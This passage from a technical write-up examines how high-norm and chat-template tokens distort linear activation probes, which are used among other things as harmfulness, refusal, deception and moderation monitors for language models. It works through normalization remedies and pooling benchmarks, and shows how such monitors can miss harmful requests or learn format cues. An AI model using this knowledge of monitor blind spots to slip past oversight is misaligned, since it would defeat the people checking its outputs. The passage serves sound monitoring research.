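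The AUROCs of individual concepts would be more informative than any average, because two different problems could both produce an average of 0.72. If the BOS token had the highest score in every text for half of the concepts, an otherwise good detector would have AUROCs of exactly 0.5 on those concepts and near 0.94 on the rest. A detector with poorly chosen directions would have AUROCs spread over a wide range, with no cluster expected at 0.5.

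## Rescaling activations instead of removing tokens

A token mask works only if it covers the high-norm tokens in each model, and a single missed token can still determine a pooled score. Rescaling keeps every token but changes the size of its activations. It helps only if it shrinks the activations of high-norm tokens more than those of other tokens, and some standard formulas don't do this.

The table applies the main remedies to the earlier invented example, in which the first token has a coordinate of 3,000 along s and ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 10 along each of 100 directions. "Length alone" is the AUROC for telling 100-token texts from 120-token texts when neither expresses the concept, so 0.5 is ideal. "DiffMean detector" is the AUROC of the detector trained on 120-token positives and 100-token negatives, then tested on texts whose length is unrelated to the label.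 Leaving out the first token gave that detector an AUROC of about 0.99. The figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the remedy is applied in both fitting and scoring and that s lies along one coordinate.

| Remedy | First token along s | Standard deviation of ordinary tokens along s | Length alone | DiffMean detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 10 | above 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Unit length | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
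| RMSNorm without learned weights | 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Standardizing, statistics without first tokens | 300 | 1 | above 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Standardizing, statistics with first tokens | 10.9 | 0.037 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dividing everything by 100 | 30 | 0.1 | above 0.99 | 0.6 |
| Clipping at ±30 | 30 | about 10 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Median | 3,000, but only its rank counts | 10 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 5% | dropped | 10 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

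### Unit length

The simplest remedy divides each state by its norm before pooling:

h / ‖h‖

In the example, the divisor is 3,000 for the first token and about 100 for the others. The first token adds 1/n to the pooled coordinate, which is 0.0100 for 100 tokens and 0.0083 for 120. The noise from the other tokens has a standard deviation of almost 0.01, so the AUROC falls to 0.55.

The remaining effect can be larger in a real model, because a first token of length 1 stands out more when ordinary states spread over more directions. If ordinary states spread evenly over 4,096 directions instead of 100, the component of an ordinary length-1 token along s would have a standard deviation of 1/64, and the AUROC would be 0.79. Real states are less evenly spread, so the actual AUROC is hard to predict.

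Rescaling helps DiffMean more reliably. It shrinks the length term in w from −5 to −0.0017, but the concept term only from 3 to 0.03. With max pooling, each token's score becomes its cosine with w. To match the highest score among ordinary tokens, the first token must now have a cosine of 0.26, up from about 0.009. PCA is harder to fix. First tokens account for under 1% of the variance after rescaling, down from 88%, but all of their variance lies along s, as with LAT's scaled pairs, so s can still become the first component.

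The division has to come before pooling. Dividing the pooled mean by its own norm leaves an AUROC of about 0.8 along s and also makes other directions depend on length. The pooled norm is about 32 for 100 tokens and 27 for 120, mostly because of the first token. A concept component of 3 therefore becomes 0.095 in the shorter text and 0.11 in the longer one, although it did not depend on length before the division.

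### The model's own RMSNorm

Llama-style models normalize a state before each block with RMSNorm, which for a state with d coordinates is

√d · h / ‖h‖

followed by a learned weight for each coordinate. Without the weights, this is unit length times a constant, so every AUROC is the same as for unit length.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that RMSNorm turns high-norm states into sparse vectors that are nearly the same for all high-norm tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, these tokens' states point in varying directions until the block that creates the massive activations, after which their pairwise cosine similarities approach 1. Normalization keeps this shared direction and shrinks everything else. Further growth of the massive activations hardly changes the normalized vector, which is already close to its limit.

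In LLaMA2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, the first token's two largest published values are 2,622 and 1,547. RMSNorm reduces them to about 55 and 33, and reduces a median coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. In an ordinary state whose coordinates all have size 0.2, each would become 1, so the first token's other coordinates get less than a hundredth of their usual weight. For the first full stop, whose norm is about 930, a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.014. Rescaling therefore keeps these tokens in the pool, but they contribute mostly a constant.

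RMSNorm equalizes token lengths, but its learned weights can partly undo this. Shi and colleagues measured the length of RMSNorm's weighted output in Qwen3-4B. Before layer 7, the first token's output was about as long as those of the other tokens. At layer 7 it was much longer, even before that layer's feed-forward block had added the massive activations, because the first token's values were concentrated on coordinates with large weights. A detector that needs equal lengths should therefore leave the weights out. They make no difference to a linear probe trained without a penalty, because training can rescale each coordinate of w to compensate, but DiffMean has no training step that could do this.

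### Standardizing each coordinate

Standardizing subtracts a coordinate's mean over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation:

zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Rescaling applies the same shift and divisor to every token, and therefore to the pooled mean. The texts stay in the same order along each coordinate, so the AUROC of a single coordinate can't change. Text length still separates the classes along s just as well as it did before.

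The size of that coordinate relative to the others can change depending on which tokens supply the statistics. If the statistics come from ordinary tokens only, σ is 10 in every coordinate and the proportions stay the same. If they come from 120-token texts including their first tokens, σ along s rises to about 273. After rescaling, ordinary tokens have a standard deviation of 0.037 in that coordinate, compared with 1 in the others.

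This contamination helps DiffMean because it shrinks the length term in w from −5 to about −0.02, but the concept term only from 3 to 0.3. Excluding first tokens from the statistics while leaving them in the pool therefore produces a worse detector than including them in both.

Regularized probes behave similarly. Their training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When σ is 273 rather than 10, a weight must be about 27 times larger to give the coordinate the same influence, which makes its penalty about 745 times larger. Training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, suppressing both the length cue and any concept information that ordinary tokens hold in that coordinate.

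DiffMean on standardized states is equivalent to dividing each coordinate of the original difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ by σⱼ², because both w and the state contribute one factor of 1/σⱼ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a more general version, which also takes correlations between coordinates into account:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance of the states within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the strength of the adjustment. A very large λ recovers the DiffMean direction.

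Sadeghi and Becker fitted these directions to true and false answers and to positive and negative reviews, using the state of each text's last token. In Gemma-3-12B, plain DiffMean had AUROCs of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, while the best adjusted directions reached 0.968 and 0.978. The first token can't have caused the low scores, since the detector didn't use it. A few very large coordinates in the last tokens' states are a plausible cause, though they did not test this.

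Adjusting for covariance corrects a length effect only if length varies within the training classes. Suppose the invented training texts are pooled first, and their lengths vary by 20 tokens within each class. The coordinate along s then varies widely within each class, so the adjustment shrinks its weight, and the test AUROC rises from 0.6 to about 0.98. If every positive text had exactly 120 tokens and every negative text had 100, the coordinate would look like a reliable signal, and its weight would stay large.

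Dividing all states by one global factor, such as their average norm, multiplies every linear score by the same positive number, so the AUROC stays the same under both mean and max pooling. This rescaling can still be useful before training a regularized probe, where it has the same effect as changing the penalty.

### Clipping, and why thresholds don't transfer

Clipping limits each coordinate to a fixed range:

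clip(hⱼ) = max(−c, min(c, hⱼ))

Clipping at c = 30, or three ordinary standard deviations, reduces the first token's coordinate from 3,000 to 30, and length alone then gives an AUROC of 0.51. Unlike scaling to unit length, clipping doesn't affect the token's other coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, a limit of 5 would reduce the full stop's massive activations and leave its median coordinates at 0.2, the same size as in other tokens. Clipping is therefore the better choice if the full stop carries information about the sentence before it. But clipping also flattens the outlier features of ordinary tokens.

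The clipping limit can't be the same for all models. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-class variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.1 and roughly 63 to 84. A limit of 1 is therefore ten standard deviations in Llama and less than 2% of one in Gemma. If all coordinates varied by the average amount, clipping at 1 would do almost nothing in Llama and would replace most of Gemma's coordinates with 1 or -1. A few huge coordinates may account for much of Gemma's average variance, so a typical coordinate could vary far less. The overall scale still differs greatly, with state norms of about 10 in Llama and 40,000 in Gemma.

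*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that activations differ greatly between models, reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure presumably leaves out the first token, which has massive activations in that model. The largest activation reported for a model can therefore depend on which tokens the researchers read.

A limit expressed in standard deviations of ordinary tokens avoids the problem. Sadeghi and Becker similarly express λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance. The best directions for detection used one to three times this variance in all three models, although the raw values of λ differed by a factor of more than 100,000.

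### Medians and trimmed means

A median or trimmed mean keeps the states unchanged but combines them differently. The median takes the middle value in each coordinate. A 5% trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest 5% of the values and averages the rest. Under either rule, a value of 3,000 in the first token's coordinate has almost the same effect as a value of 300, because only its rank matters.

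The median is noisier than the mean. In the invented test set, where every ordinary token of a positive text is 3 units higher on average, the median separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the trimmed mean. Both the median and the trimmed mean do badly when only a few tokens express the concept. Suppose five of a text's 110 tokens are 66 units higher and the rest are unchanged. The mean still rises by 3, but the median rises by only about 0.6, and trimming 5% from each end removes all five tokens.

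Pooling states and pooling scores also give different results here, as they do with the maximum. In "Terrible soup again", the coordinate medians are (1, 1), which score 0, while the median of the three token scores is 1. Trimming the scores is safer against high-norm tokens. It removes the first token's score if that score is extreme, whatever the direction of w, and an ordinary score does little harm.

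### Dominant coordinates in cosine similarity

Researchers encountered the same problem in similarity measures before the term "massive activations" existed. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few coordinates, with high variance and means far from zero, dominate the cosine similarity between word representations in language models.

To see why, take two unrelated states with 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2 and a cosine near 0. If one coordinate becomes 2,000 in both, the cosine rises to

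2,000² / (2,000² + 12.8²) ≈ 0.99996

although the other 4,095 coordinates still have nothing in common. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the general form of this argument to explain why high-norm tokens from different images look nearly identical to one another.

Timkey and van Schijndel consider three corrections. The first standardizes each coordinate. The second, which Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for older word vectors, subtracts the mean and removes the top principal components. The suggested number to remove is d/100, or about 41 for 4,096 coordinates. If a detector only needs the direction of s removed, this would also remove about 40 others, any of which could contain the concept. The third is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each coordinate by its rank within the vector. In the example above, the shared outlier would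 raise the rank correlation by only about 0.0007. This method also needs no statistics from a larger collection of texts.

The effect of such a correction depends on the texts. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) standardized the coordinates and compared the ranking of similarity scores before and after. For LLaMA2, the two rankings correlated at 0.960 on natural English sentences, so standardizing barely changed the order. On neutral English sentences, the correlation was only 0.650.

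Large coordinates can also make concept directions look more alike than they are. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a direction for negation in each of four languages and compared them by cosine similarity. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, single massive coordinates dominated the directions' norms and substantially inflated the similarity between languages. The paper sets these coordinates to zero before computing any cosines for the Gemma models.

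The same step could repair a detector. In LLaMA2-7B, setting coordinates 1415 and 2533 of w to zero would remove most of the first token's score while keeping every token in the pool. It would also discard any information ordinary tokens carry in those two coordinates, but that is probably little, since Delisle and Tan's classifiers did about as well without the entire first principal component.

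### Summing and binarizing features

Thresholds can also be applied after pooling. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used sparse autoencoders to turn each token's state into feature strengths, one for each learned direction. They summed each feature over all tokens, set sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained a logistic regression on the result.

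A BOS token adds the same amount to every text's sum, whatever the text's length, so the s/n term that appears in a mean doesn't arise. Binarizing then limits the effect of a huge feature strength, because sums of 500 and 2 both become 1. But if the BOS token alone pushes a feature's sum above 1, that feature equals 1 in every text and carries no information, even if ordinary tokens express it in only one of the classes.

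Sums also depend on text length. Suppose a feature fires with a strength of 0.6 about once every 60 tokens, regardless of the concept. Its sum averages 0.6 in a 60-token text and 1.2 in a 120-token text, so the feature is more likely to be marked 1 for the longer text. With thousands of features, a classifier could estimate text length from the number of ones.

In tests on Gemma 2 models, the binarized sums beat both a classifier based on word counts and a probe on the last token's state. For toxicity detection in several languages, the sums had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probe. Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features of each token before summing. This sometimes did slightly better without binarizing, and binarizing could make it worse. None of these results shows that binarizing corrects an effect of high-norm tokens.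 The last-token probe doesn't pool, so comparing it with the binarized sums changes both the features and the pooling.

### When the norm carries information

Scaling to unit length and applying RMSNorm both discard the norms of ordinary tokens as well as those of outliers. Suppose an anger detector has w = (1, 0), a mildly angry token has the state (3, 4), and a furious one has (30, 40). Their raw scores are 3 and 30, but after scaling to unit length both score 0.6. Standardizing, or clipping with a high enough limit, would preserve the difference.

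If two states differ only in norm, the model's next block receives the same input from both, because it works on a normalized copy. The norm still affects later layers, because adding the same block output changes the direction of a short state more than that of a long one. A detector that reads the raw state can use the norm directly.

A classifier that sees only the norms of ordinary tokens can show whether they predict the label. If they do, one option is to shorten only the states above a limit c:

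h · min(1, c/‖h‖)

In the invented example, ordinary norms stay close to 100, so a limit of 150 leaves those tokens unchanged and reduces the first token's norm from 3,000 to 150. Length alone then gives an AUROC of 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.55 for unit length.

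## Delimiter and chat-template tokens that carry information

Leaving a fixed BOS token out of the pool loses no information about the text, because the token's state is the same in every text. The full stop at the end of a sentence and the template tokens after a user's message are different, because attention can carry information about the preceding text into their states. For some concepts, these tokens may be the best place to detect the concept.

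### What only a late token can reflect

Under causal attention, a token in a 100-token message can attend to about half of the message on average, and only the last token can attend to all of it. If a review ends "and I would love this place if I were a cockroach", the states of the early words can't reflect the insult, but the states of all the template tokens after the message can.

The states of template tokens also vary less for irrelevant reasons. Any token's state depends partly on which token it is, and the last word of a message differs from text to text. The marker that ends a user's turn is always the same, so its states can differ only because of what came before it. The model computes the first word of its answer from the state of the last template token before the answer. If that word depends on whether the model will refuse, information about refusal has to reach that state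 by the final layer.

Delimiters have a similar advantage within a text, since a full stop comes after the whole sentence. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) cites Tigges et al. (2023), who used linear classifiers to show that models tend to summarize sentiment at intermediate tokens such as punctuation and certain nouns. A mask that drops every full stop would discard some of these summaries. The loss may be partial, because tokens in the next sentence can attend to the full stop and copy information from it.

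### Catch, tag, release

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a way that sinks in the middle of a text could help the model. First, a sink catches the attention of many later tokens. When a later token puts nearly all its attention weight on the sink, the attention head's output for that token is close to the sink's value vector. The head therefore adds nearly the same vector, called a tag, to the state of every caught token. The tagged tokens then continue through the residual stream (the release), and a later layer can use the tag to pick them out.

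They looked for each step in Phi-3 Medium. One attention head in layer 3 had two sinks, and each drew attention from tokens that came after it. When they projected that head's outputs onto the top two or three principal components, the tokens grouped by the sink they had attended to. The inputs to the feed-forward block in layer 17 showed a similar grouping.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model used the tags, but the grouping shows only that something persisted from layer 3 to layer 17. Tokens that share a sink also tend to be neighbours, so their states could be similar because they share a topic or a position.

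A small worked model shows more clearly how a tag could be useful. The task is to average the numbers that come after a separator, whose position varies. Each number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −c), where c is large. The table follows the sequence 3, 1, separator, 0, 1, 2 with c = 20, using the weights that Zhang and colleagues specify:

| Token | Starting vector | After the first attention layer | Attention weight in the second layer |
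|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −20) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 19) | 1/3 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 19) | 1/3 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 19) | 1/3 |

In the first layer, the three numbers after the separator attend almost entirely to it, and each gains about 20 in its second coordinate. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to every token with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates, which gives the right answer, 1. As c grows, the output approaches the exact average for any sequence.

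The theorem proves that a model with these weights computes the average. It doesn't rule out other weights that compute it without a sink, so it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that averaging necessitates this mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its size. One method preserves the simple, low-rank part of the weight matrices, which they identify as the source of the sinks. The models compressed with the other two methods, which don't preserve this part, lost some sinks. All three methods did about equally well on multiple-choice questions without worked examples, but the one that preserved the low-rank part did increasingly better than the others as the prompt included more examples, up to five. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep the examples apart, but the evidence is indirect because compression methods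 differ in more than their effect on sinks.

The worked model is a weaker argument for keeping delimiters in a pool than it may seem. The separator has the state (0, 0), and the tags are on the tokens after it. If a detector leaves the separator out of the pool but the model still processes it, every tag stays in the pool. Leaving it out raises the mean of the second coordinate from 9.5 to 11.4.

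That mean mostly measures how much of the text comes after the separator, which depends on layout. If complaints tend to have an early first line break, a tag could make a detector respond to the line break even though the mask drops it. Masking delimiters can't fix this because ordinary tokens carry the effect.

### Truth in the tags

Zhang, Khan and Papyan later revised the paper under the title *Attention Sinks* (2025). They added probing experiments and report that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. This is the most direct claim in the literature that sinks help transmit a concept someone might want to detect.

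What this means for token masks depends on how information about truth gets into the tag. A tag is roughly the sink's value vector multiplied by the attention weight, so either factor can vary between texts. First, the value vector may differ between true and false statements. Because the model computes this vector from the sink's state, the state must then contain the information too, and masking out a delimiter would discard some of it. Second, the value vector may stay the same while tokens attend to the sink more strongly in one class. The information would then be only in the tokens that receive the tag, and the sink's state would be useless to a detector. For a fixed BOS token, only the second case is possible.

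Attention to sink tokens can help detect hallucinations. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the average attention that each position receives in every head, keeps the highest values, and trains a classifier on them. The paper reports state-of-the-art results across popular datasets and models. These results are no reason to put BOS states back into a pool, because the classifier uses attention weights rather than token states, and a BOS token could receive 50% of the attention in one answer and 80% in another while its state stays the same.

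The classifier in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* relied more on sinks whose value vectors have large norms. Earlier work associated sinks with unusually small value vectors, which let an attention head add almost nothing to the hidden states. A sink with a large value vector changes the states of the tokens that attend to it, as the catch, tag, release mechanism requires. These findings may therefore describe different sinks.

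### Which tokens act as constant biases

The main alternative to the catch, tag, release account is that massive activations act as constant biases, fixed amounts that the model has learned to add. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the bias account describes the sink at the first token, while catch, tag, release describes later sinks, whose positions depend on the text.

The split does not fully hold for LLaMA2-7B, where a later sink can also hold constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's massive activations with their averages, including those at the first full stop or newline, and found no loss in performance.

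The two accounts are compatible at that full stop because the experiment replaced the values without changing their positions. In the worked model, c is 20 in every sequence, so replacing it with its average would change nothing. The useful information is the separator's position. A delimiter can have constant massive activations, mark a boundary that varies from text to text, and hold a summary of the sentence in its other coordinates. For a detector, the summary is the part worth keeping, and clipping or zeroing the massive coordinates would preserve it.

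Sinks that form in the middle layers are less promising. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* studied them across 11 model families and reports that they are tokens with little meaning of their own. Feed-forward blocks turn these tokens' states towards the BOS token's direction, which makes them more alike, so a detector that needs information from one of them would probably do better at an earlier layer.

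There is a complete case for dropping a fixed BOS token and a strong case for dropping the massive coordinates of any token. The published evidence favours testing a delimiter's remaining coordinates over excluding them automatically.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A chat template usually puts several tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. In Llama-3.1, these include the word "assistant" between markers that open and close a header, followed by a newline. They look like pure formatting, and a rule such as "drop all special tokens" removes most of them.

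Template tokens after the message also rarely need removing because of their norms. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the one delimiter with massive activations is often in the opening part of a template or system prompt. A norm threshold would then keep the template tokens after the message, while a list of forbidden tokens would discard them.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the template tokens after it. Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so ordinary data can't separate harmfulness from refusal. The paper therefore includes harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and examines how their states cluster at each position. It concludes that the last instruction token encodes whether the request is harmful, and that the template tokens encode whether the model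 will refuse.

The best token position to read from therefore depends on the concept. Masking the template tokens would barely reduce a harmfulness detector's performance, but it would remove the main position that a refusal detector reads from.

A detector trained at the wrong token position can also learn the wrong concept. Suppose someone trains a harmfulness detector on the template tokens, and in the training data the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. The detector could learn refusal instead of harmfulness and still separate the training data perfectly. Now suppose that in the test data the model refuses 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If the score depends only on refusal, a harmful request outranks a harmless one in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of pairs and ties in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. The AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80, even though the detector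 misses every harmful request that the model answers, which are the requests it is needed to catch.

### Templates that reveal the label

Template tokens confound concept detection when the classes have different formats. If only the deceptive conversations in a dataset have a system prompt, a detector that pools over the system prompt's tokens can separate the classes perfectly, whether or not the model represents deception.

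Masking the system prompt out of the pool doesn't fix this, because the model has already processed those tokens and every later token could attend to them. The user's words and the template tokens before the answer may all have slightly different states because a system prompt came first. Texts in all classes need the same format before they go into the model.

Turn structure can cause the same problem. A conversation with five turns has more headers than one with a single turn, so if most positive examples are long conversations, the number of headers predicts the label. This could happen in Tillman and Mossing's moderation set, which experts labelled for content such as harassment and violence, because it mixes raw text with complete and partial conversations. They separated chat from non-chat passages just by checking for special conversation tags, and a detector could do the same. They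 used the split to test whether detectors trained on one format also work on the other.

For some of their detectors, they also rewrote each conversation as plain text, with "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the messages, and put the result inside a single new user message. This gives every passage the same outer template, but "User:" and "Assistant:" still occur only in passages that began as conversations, so a detector that pools over the passage can still pick up the format.

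When both classes share a template, the tokens before the user's message are less harmful because they can't reveal the label directly. In texts of equal length they only dilute the mean, as with the template tokens that Bajwa and Poesio removed. In texts of different lengths, they can change the ranking even without high norms. Suppose 40 opening tokens each score 5, the words of a positive text average 1, and those of a negative text average 0. Counting one token per word, a positive text of 100 words has a mean of (200 + 100)/140 ≈ 2.14. A negative text of 50 words has a mean of 200/90 ≈ 2.22, so it ranks higher unless we drop the opening tokens.

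A mask can therefore always exclude a template's opening tokens, but the closing tokens may be worth keeping if the classes have matching formats, because they could hold the best summary of the text.

### Selecting a token by its attention to a prefix

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted concept directions in Llama-3.1-8B from each of the four template tokens at the end of the prompt. The results were very different, even though the tokens are only a few positions apart. They measured how well the directions steer the model, not how well they detect a concept, so the results are only indirect evidence about detection.

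They took 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked for the model's thoughts on each. Half of the prompts also began with a prefix that activates a concept, for example an instruction to answer as someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four template tokens. For each of 512 concepts, a supervised method called a recursive feature machine then found a direction that distinguishes the two halves by the state of one token. The table gives the share of concepts for which steering succeeded:

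| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header opens | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Header closes | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Newline | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

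The best token depends on the type of concept. The marker that opens the header works for 74.5% of fears, while the closing marker works for only 10.3%. For moods, the closing marker is far better. Davarmanesh and colleagues found a similar trend when they extracted directions with DiffMean, PCA, and linear and logistic regression.

The last row comes from a rule that picks one of the four tokens separately at each layer. The rule sums each token's attention to the prefix tokens, takes the highest sum over the prompts that have a prefix, and picks the token for which this maximum is largest. The idea is that a token that attends strongly to the prefix is likely to carry information about the concept. Testing every combination would be infeasible, since four tokens and 32 layers give 4³² of them.

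Davarmanesh and colleagues emphasize the improvement from 49.3% to 78.2% because an earlier study always used the marker that closes the header. The marker that opens the header would have been a stronger baseline, at 61.3%, and picking the best fixed token for each concept class would have averaged 73.5%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from matching the token to the kind of concept, and the rule clearly beats every fixed token only for the experts class.

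They also tried choosing the token whose states differ most in norm between prompts with and without the prefix. This worked less well, perhaps because states can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. Such a rule risks selecting high-norm tokens, since even a small relative change in a very large state is large in absolute terms.

An adaptation of the attention rule should exclude the BOS token from the prefix total. As a sink, the BOS token could receive most of the attention from all four tokens, and the rule would then select the token that attends most to it instead of to the concept. The rule also needs a prefix, which ordinary labelled texts lack, so it can't directly choose tokens for a detector trained on texts such as real complaints.

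### Prompted probing

In prompted probing, Tillman and Mossing create a good reading position by putting a passage into a template that asks a question about it, such as whether it contains violence, and allows only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. A linear classifier then reads the state of the last token, just before the model would answer. They tested this on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognizing wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

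Prompted probing did much better than the same kind of classifier without a question, especially when there were few training examples or the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts. Tillman and Mossing recommend it whenever enough compute is available.

One version of the template names the category before and after the passage, while another names it only afterwards. The second version needs less compute because the model can process the passage once and then process a short question for each category. With a 1,000-token passage, ten categories and 40-token questions, the model processes about 1,400 tokens instead of more than 10,000.

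In the version that needs less compute, the question comes after the passage, so under causal attention the passage's states are the same whether the question is about violence or harassment. If a detector masks out everything except the passage, it loses the entire effect of the question, and the extra computation is wasted.

Tillman and Mossing also tried scaling each state in the passage to unit length and averaging the results, which did substantially worse than reading the last token. Scaling limits each token's share of the mean to 1/n in a passage of n tokens, so a first token with a very large norm can't explain the gap. The cause is more likely to be dilution or the smaller amount of context available to early tokens.

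Part of prompted probing's advantage may come from consistent formatting. Without the question, existing conversations kept their original form, so the last token could be at the end of a message in one example and mid-message in another. With the question, the classifier always reads the same template token. Tillman and Mossing did not separate this effect from the effect of asking the question. A neutral ending, such as a request to continue, would be a useful comparison.

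EleutherAI's *attention probes* reports that classifiers on the mean state beat last-token classifiers on the MOSAIC group of datasets but did worse on the Neurons-In-A-Haystack group. The post also tests detectors that learn how much weight to give each token. These detectors don't need a fixed mask, but they can learn to put their weight on a template token that reveals the label.

### A probe on the disputed tokens alone

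A small experiment can show whether to drop a group of tokens for a given model, layer and concept, by training a classifier, or probe, on only those tokens. The texts in both classes need the same system prompt, number of turns and template, and similar lengths and punctuation.

The best way to test delimiters is to use one per text, such as the last full stop, because a probe trained on a sum or average over all of them could respond to how many there are. Standardizing the coordinates before fitting the probe keeps those with massive activations from dominating the fit. Each template position needs its own probe, because neighbouring template tokens gave very different results in Llama-3.1-8B.

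A probe on the opening template tokens is a control. The states of these tokens should be identical in every text, so the probe's AUROC should be about 0.5, as it was for Agarwal's classifiers on the first token. A clearly higher AUROC means that the formats don't match, in which case a good result from the disputed tokens would prove nothing.

With 150 test texts in each class, the AUROC of an uninformative probe varies by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.033. An AUROC of 0.55 is therefore not a reason to keep a token, but 0.65 would be.

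An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that the tokens carry information, but the rest of the text may carry the same information. Two more probes settle this, one on the pooled state of the other tokens and one on that state together with the state of the disputed token. The results point to different decisions:

| Disputed tokens alone | Gain when added to the other tokens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | None | Drop them |
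| Well above 0.5 | None | Drop them, since the other tokens suffice |
| Well above 0.5 | Clear | Keep them, with their own weights |

These tokens need their own weights because a mean dilutes their signal. If a template token's score is 30 points higher in positive texts and the other 99 tokens show no difference, the mean rises by only 0.3. A detector that reads the template token separately keeps the full 30-point difference and can still use a masked mean for the other tokens.

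## Comparisons of pooling rules: PoolBench and a study of truthfulness and sentiment

Two studies scored the same texts with several pooling rules and kept most other choices fixed. In PoolBench, Agarwal compared 19 rules on 17 concepts, and 14 of the rules scored within about 0.02 AUROC of each other. Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token, the maximum and the mean on two concepts. The maximum always performed worse than the last token, even though they excluded special tokens. Neither study ran one rule with and without high-norm tokens, so the evidence about these tokens comes from comparing rules that treat them differently.

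### Nineteen rules on the same passages

PoolBench has 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets, with concepts ranging from academic tone to toxicity. The AUROCs come from five-fold cross-validation on about 700 positive and 700 negative passages per concept. One rule was meant to select tokens by their grammatical relations, but its parser found none, so it defaulted to the plain mean, which leaves 18 distinct rules. The table shows ten of them, with scores averaged over the concepts.

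| Rule | Definition | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Means of four consecutive parts, averaged | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Attention-weighted | States weighted by the attention each token receives | 0.7747 | 0.7650 | 0.7710 | 0.7702 |
| Mean | Average of all states | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
| Norm | Average of all states after scaling each to length 1 | 0.7675 | 0.7733 | 0.7669 | 0.7692 |
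| Content words | Average over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.7661 | 0.7731 | 0.7660 | 0.7684 |
| Random | State of one randomly chosen token | 0.7661 | 0.7718 | 0.7568 | 0.7649 |
| Last token | State of the last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| Maximum | Largest value in each coordinate | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |
| CLS | State of the first token | 0.6624 | 0.6669 | 0.6605 | 0.6633 |
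| First token | State of the first token | 0.5003 | 0.4981 | 0.5071 | 0.5018 |

Some of these definitions can't match what the code computed. The CLS and first-token rules have the same definition but very different scores. The random rule scores almost the same as the mean. In Llama, both score 0.9998 for academic tone, and they score 0.8772 and 0.8782 for film-review sentiment. A single random token is unlikely to match an average over hundreds, so the code may average a random sample of tokens.

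The winning rule's gain of 0.010 is also puzzling, because the rule barely differs from the plain mean. It splits the passage into four parts and averages their means. If the number of tokens is divisible by four, the result is exactly the plain mean. Otherwise, in a passage of 300 to 500 tokens, the last part is at most three tokens shorter than the others, so its tokens get at most about 4% more weight.

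These mismatches matter for whether the mean includes special tokens. The written definition averages over every token, with no mask. But if the code differs from the definitions elsewhere, it could also drop special tokens.

### The first token as a control

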